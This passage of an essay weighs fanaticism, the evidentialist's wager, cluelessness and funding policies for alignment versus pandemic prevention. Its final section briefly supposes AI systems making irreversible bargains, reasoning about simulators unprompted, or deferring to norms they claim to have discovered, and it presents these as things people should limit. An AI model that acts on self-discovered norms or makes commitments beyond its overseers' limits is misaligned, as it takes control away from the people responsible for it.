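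*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) makes a similar complaint, using ancient Egypt instead of the galaxies, and concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view. Harris's summary of the argument gives the example of a donor with £1,500. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another hopes to simulate brains that could go on living indefinitely, but admits that this is probably impossible. If the expected value of giving to the second charity is high enough, a fanatic would give it the money.

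Someone who is unsure which side is right may still end up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if she treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility across theories, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes her reckless overall. They see this as a possible reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

### Which arguments are long shots

Most of the cosmic arguments don't resemble the mugging, because nobody has shown that their central claims are very improbable:

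| Claim | Rough support | Effect on the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens would use much of what humanity leaves | Estimates from under 1% to 84% of resources, depending on the reasoning | Lowers the cost of extinction |
| We live in a simulation | Published credences of about 20% to 33% | Lowers the value of the far future and, in Tomasik's model, raises that of near-term help |
| Choices are evidence about distant agents | About 20% of philosophers in one survey take one box | Raises the stakes enormously |
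| People could create infinite value | No defensible estimate | Raises the stakes without limit |
| A particular experiment would make simulators shut us down | No defensible estimate | Puts everything on Earth at risk |

Only the arguments in the last two rows resemble Pascal's muggings. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* separates low objective chances, such as those in a lottery, from low credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works. The probabilities in these two rows are of the second kind, and a person who writes down "one in a trillion" for either can't tell whether she is off by a factor of a million.

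An argument can be likely to be correct even if acting on it has only a tiny chance of making a difference. The same is true of the case for ordinary work on AI risk. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint instead of a wallet and supports the request with realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect humanity's future. Defenders of work on the far future often argue that people wear seatbelts for a similarly small chance of benefit. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* answers that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and that buckling up is part of a policy against that larger risk.

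The same reply can support work on AI safety. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a paper in which Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities should consider what everyone working on a problem can achieve together. She thinks $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Nobody can give a comparable estimate for $1 billion spent on bargaining with simulators.

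### The evidentialist's wager

If we are unsure which decision theory is correct, the larger stakes might decide some of these questions. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be correct.

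In one version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the closed box contains ten doses only if a 99% reliable predictor expected the player to take it alone. Under EDT, taking only the closed box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both always saves one more life.

If the player gives EDT a credence of 1%, the weighted stakes are 0.088 lives for EDT and 0.99 for CDT, so she should take both boxes. Suppose similar people elsewhere face similar choices, and her taking one box raises the chance that each of them does the same by one percentage point. Each person then adds 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes before weighting and nothing to CDT's, so the weighted stakes are equal when there are 1,025 such people.

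There could easily be more copies. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. If one in a billion of those people faced such a choice, the wager would work for anyone with a credence in EDT above about one in a million. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero is enough under one leading method of comparing outcomes. The wager therefore looks reasonable at a credence of 1%, but becomes fanatical as the number of copies grows.

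One thought experiment supports hedging between decision theories. A book arrives from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. Paying seems obviously sensible when lives depend on the choice. Yet each theory, if taken as certain, implies that the player should save the $5 and choose at once. Paying for the book makes sense only if uncertainty about the theories should affect what she does.

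Hedging between CDT and EDT requires a common scale for the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues use the same values for outcomes under both, since the theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good a saved life is. A critic could object that this choice of scale settles the result in advance. For example, if total and average utilitarianism are scaled to agree about a world of one person, total utilitarianism has a billion times the stakes in a world of a billion people, so it nearly always determines the decision.

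They reply that CDT can win instead. Suppose the player has an evil twin who makes the same choice but gives his winnings, half the size of hers, to a charity that undoes her charity's work. With $10,000 in the open box and up to $20,000 in the closed one, CDT's stakes are $10,000 and EDT's fall from $9,600 to $4,800. So EDT isn't guaranteed to win by definition. But with billions of well-disposed copies, EDT would still outweigh CDT, which was the critic's worry.

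A person could also follow whichever theory she finds most probable instead of hedging. Showing that this is a mistake requires a theory of how to act when uncertain about theories, and people can be uncertain about that theory too. MacAskill and colleagues admit this regress is a serious problem and leave open whether hedging is correct.

A further difficulty is that some agents may be evil twins, who share the player's way of deciding but have opposite values, or who tend to do the opposite of whatever she does. MacAskill and colleagues answer that it would be a striking coincidence if these agents exactly balanced the helpful ones. But she needs to know which group is larger. If she thinks a surplus of a million good twins and a surplus of a million evil ones are equally likely, the expected surplus is zero, and her choice gives her no evidence of a better world overall.

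She has some reason to expect more good twins, since she knows of one agent, herself, with her values and her way of deciding. DiGiovanni's argument against ECL also supports the wager, because if agents who decide alike mostly share values, most of her twins are good. So the wager could make EDT govern her decision even if he is right that ECL should hardly affect it.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

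All of these calculations include only the considerations that people have noticed, and new ones may undermine their conclusions, as has happened before. The case for safety replaced the case for speed, and later arguments about simulations and aliens weakened the case for safety.

Suppose each new discovery has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict on a project. After five discoveries, a project that looks good today would have a 54% chance of still looking good. If the gains and losses were equally large, its expected value would be about 8% of the original estimate. With a 5% chance of reversal, the figures would be 80% and 59%.

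DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, thinks nobody is justified in assigning numbers like these. He argues that to prefer one action to another for the good of everyone everywhere, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence, would rank the first higher. He thinks our picture of the consequences is too coarse to give us such a reason, partly because we can't precisely evaluate the outcomes we imagine and partly because we have failed to imagine others. He calls this condition unawareness.

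Suppose project A beats project B by 10 units on the known considerations, and plausible assumptions about the unknown ones could add anything from −100 to +100 to that difference. A's advantage then lies between −90 and +110. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, holds that we can rank the projects only if one is better across the whole range. On this view, we can't rank A and B, because the range includes both positive and negative values.

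DiGiovanni argues that discovering one unknown consideration should change what we expect from the rest, so we have no reason to take the midpoint and assume that the unknown effects cancel out exactly. Intuitive guesses don't help much either, since nobody has tested them against outcomes on a galactic scale.

Ignoring an argument is also a choice, and its unknown consequences are no smaller than those of acting on it. DiGiovanni accepts that we must choose but denies that this gives us an impartial reason for either option. Honesty, compassion and other ordinary values can still guide us. This position is fair, but it doesn't justify citing cluelessness to dismiss the cosmic arguments while keeping a conventional plan for the far future, because that plan depends on the same unknown effects.

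What someone should do next depends partly on which step of his argument they reject. If they think they may set aside effects they are clueless about, they should probably help people in the near term. If they think a best guess is always legitimate, they should take into account as many strange considerations as they can. They could also accept most of the argument but make an exception for cautious measures, such as saving money until the situation is clearer.

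The dispute continues. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a contest for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays, and that the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and kept a prize of up to $50,000 open. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) simulated agents to test whether those who act on best guesses do better than those who treat options as incomparable. DiGiovanni's standing objection to claims of this kind is that they need a standard for "better" decisions, and the usual one already assumes precise probabilities.

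In practice, I think unawareness counts most heavily against projects whose only benefits depend on a long chain of guesses. A vaccine that saves a million people has done something worthwhile even if no one knows how it will affect other galaxies.

### Four policies for one budget

Someone with money to give away can't wait for philosophers to settle all this. Suppose a funder has $100 million for alignment research, pandemic prevention and research on the cosmic arguments, and for now cares only about the long-term future. The numbers are illustrative:

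- Each $1 million for alignment turns a small probability of a misaligned expanding civilization into an aligned one. Call the value of this 1.
- Each $1 million for pandemic prevention moves twice as much probability from extinction to survival. In Riché's model, two thirds of the expanding civilizations from Earth are aligned, so this is worth 1.33 if nobody else would use the space, and 0.33 if aliens would recover three quarters of the value.
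- The funder thinks these two possibilities about aliens are equally likely, which makes pandemic prevention worth 0.83 on average.

**Full expected value** favours alignment, but it may also favour doing some research first. If $1 million of research settled the question about aliens, the funder could choose the better programme in either case and get 1.17 per million instead of 1, a gain of 16.5 on the remaining $99 million. The research is therefore worth its price if it has more than about a 6% chance of settling the question before she has to spend the rest.

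On Kosonen's figure, $1 million for AI safety buys about a one-in-100-million chance of saving humanity's whole future. Suppose each $1 million of research also has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of revealing how to create a trillion times as much value as that future. The research then has 10,000 times the expected value, so a strict maximiser of expected value would give it the entire budget. Carlsmith borrows an image from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares following philosophical arguments wherever they lead to riding a train to "crazy town". A strict maximiser never gets off, although Carlsmith thinks that existing theories stop giving answers in places.

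**A probability threshold** can rule out the long shot, but whether it does depends on how the funder divides her spending. Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion rules out a single $1 million grant but permits spending all $100 million on the same research, because the combined chance is one in 100 trillion. A threshold of one in a trillion would rule out both, but anyone giving less than $100 to AI safety would then have to treat her gift as worth nothing, unless she counted other people's gifts along with her own.

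**Fixed shares** give each worldview part of the budget, however much would be at stake if it were true. Carlsmith cites Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2018 that Open Philanthropy would probably recommend at least 50% of its funds for work on the long-term future. Our funder might give 50% to that view, 45% to the interests of people alive today and 5% to the cosmic arguments. If pandemic prevention saves more people alive today per dollar than alignment does, $50 million goes to alignment, $45 million to pandemic prevention and $5 million to research on the cosmic arguments. Leaving aside whatever that research finds, this does about an eighth less for the far future than spending everything on alignment, but it limits spending on any long shot to $5 million. Nobody knows how to set the shares, though, and a view's supporters could claim a larger share by splitting it in two.

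**Deferral** means aiming for successors wise enough to answer the questions, and leaving the answers to them. It doesn't settle this choice, because the funder still has to decide whose wisdom she is willing to rely on. If only successors from Earth count, pandemic prevention is better, because it adds 1.33 units to the probability that they will exist. If wise aliens count too, alignment is better at her odds.

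| Policy | Alignment | Pandemics | Cosmic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expected value, without the long shot | $99 million, unless research favours pandemics | 0 | $1 million |
| Full expected value, with the long shot | 0 | 0 | $100 million |
| Threshold of one in a trillion | $99 million, unless research favours pandemics | 0 | $1 million |
| Fixed shares | $50 million | $45 million | $5 million |
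| Deferral to successors from Earth | 0 | $100 million | 0 |
| Deferral that includes wise aliens | $100 million | 0 | 0 |

Real programmes have diminishing returns, so most funders would spread their money more evenly than this. The research was valuable only because the two main programmes were close in value. If money spent on pandemic prevention shifted probability less than 1.5 times as much as the same amount spent on alignment, alignment would be the better choice whatever aliens did. Above six times, pandemic prevention would always be better.

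A sensible compromise is to use expected value for claims whose probabilities people can at least argue about, and to cap spending on the rest. The cap is arbitrary, but a modest loss from setting it arbitrarily is easier to accept than giving the whole budget to whoever describes the largest payoff.

### Questions that cannot wait

Deferring a question makes sense only if somebody wiser will get to answer it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that such successors will exist. People lose almost nothing by leaving them the questions whose answers only they could use, such as which distant values to support. But some answers matter only in the other 30% of cases, such as how to make a misaligned AI less likely to start wars, and these are worthless unless people find them and act on them beforehand.

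The pace of AI progress in late 2026 strengthens both halves of this reasoning. AI may soon make philosophical research much cheaper, which favours postponing whatever can wait. It also leaves less time to influence the first systems powerful enough to make lasting choices. The urgent questions are therefore mostly about training and authority:

- **Which habits does training instil?** The Kimi K2.6 result is a reason for developers to test now for accidental changes in how models decide and bargain.
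- **Which commitments may an AI make?** Developers can forbid irreversible bargains without knowing whether acausal trade works.
- **When should an AI start reasoning about distant agents and simulators?** If Finnveden is right that learning too much too early is dangerous, somebody has to decide this before capable systems do it unprompted.
- **How much should an AI defer to norms it claims to have discovered?** People have to set the limits before they hand over any power.
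- **Who may launch the first probes to other stars?** If first settlement is permanent, a government or company could settle this question for everyone simply by launching.

We can put off deciding whether we live in a simulation, how to rank infinite worlds and how closely our decisions match those of aliens, except where an answer would change how someone spends money this year. The choice between funding alignment and funding pandemic prevention may be such a case. A funder who finds the two nearly equal has a reason to pay for better estimates of alien settlement now, because she will have spent the money by the time our successors produce them.
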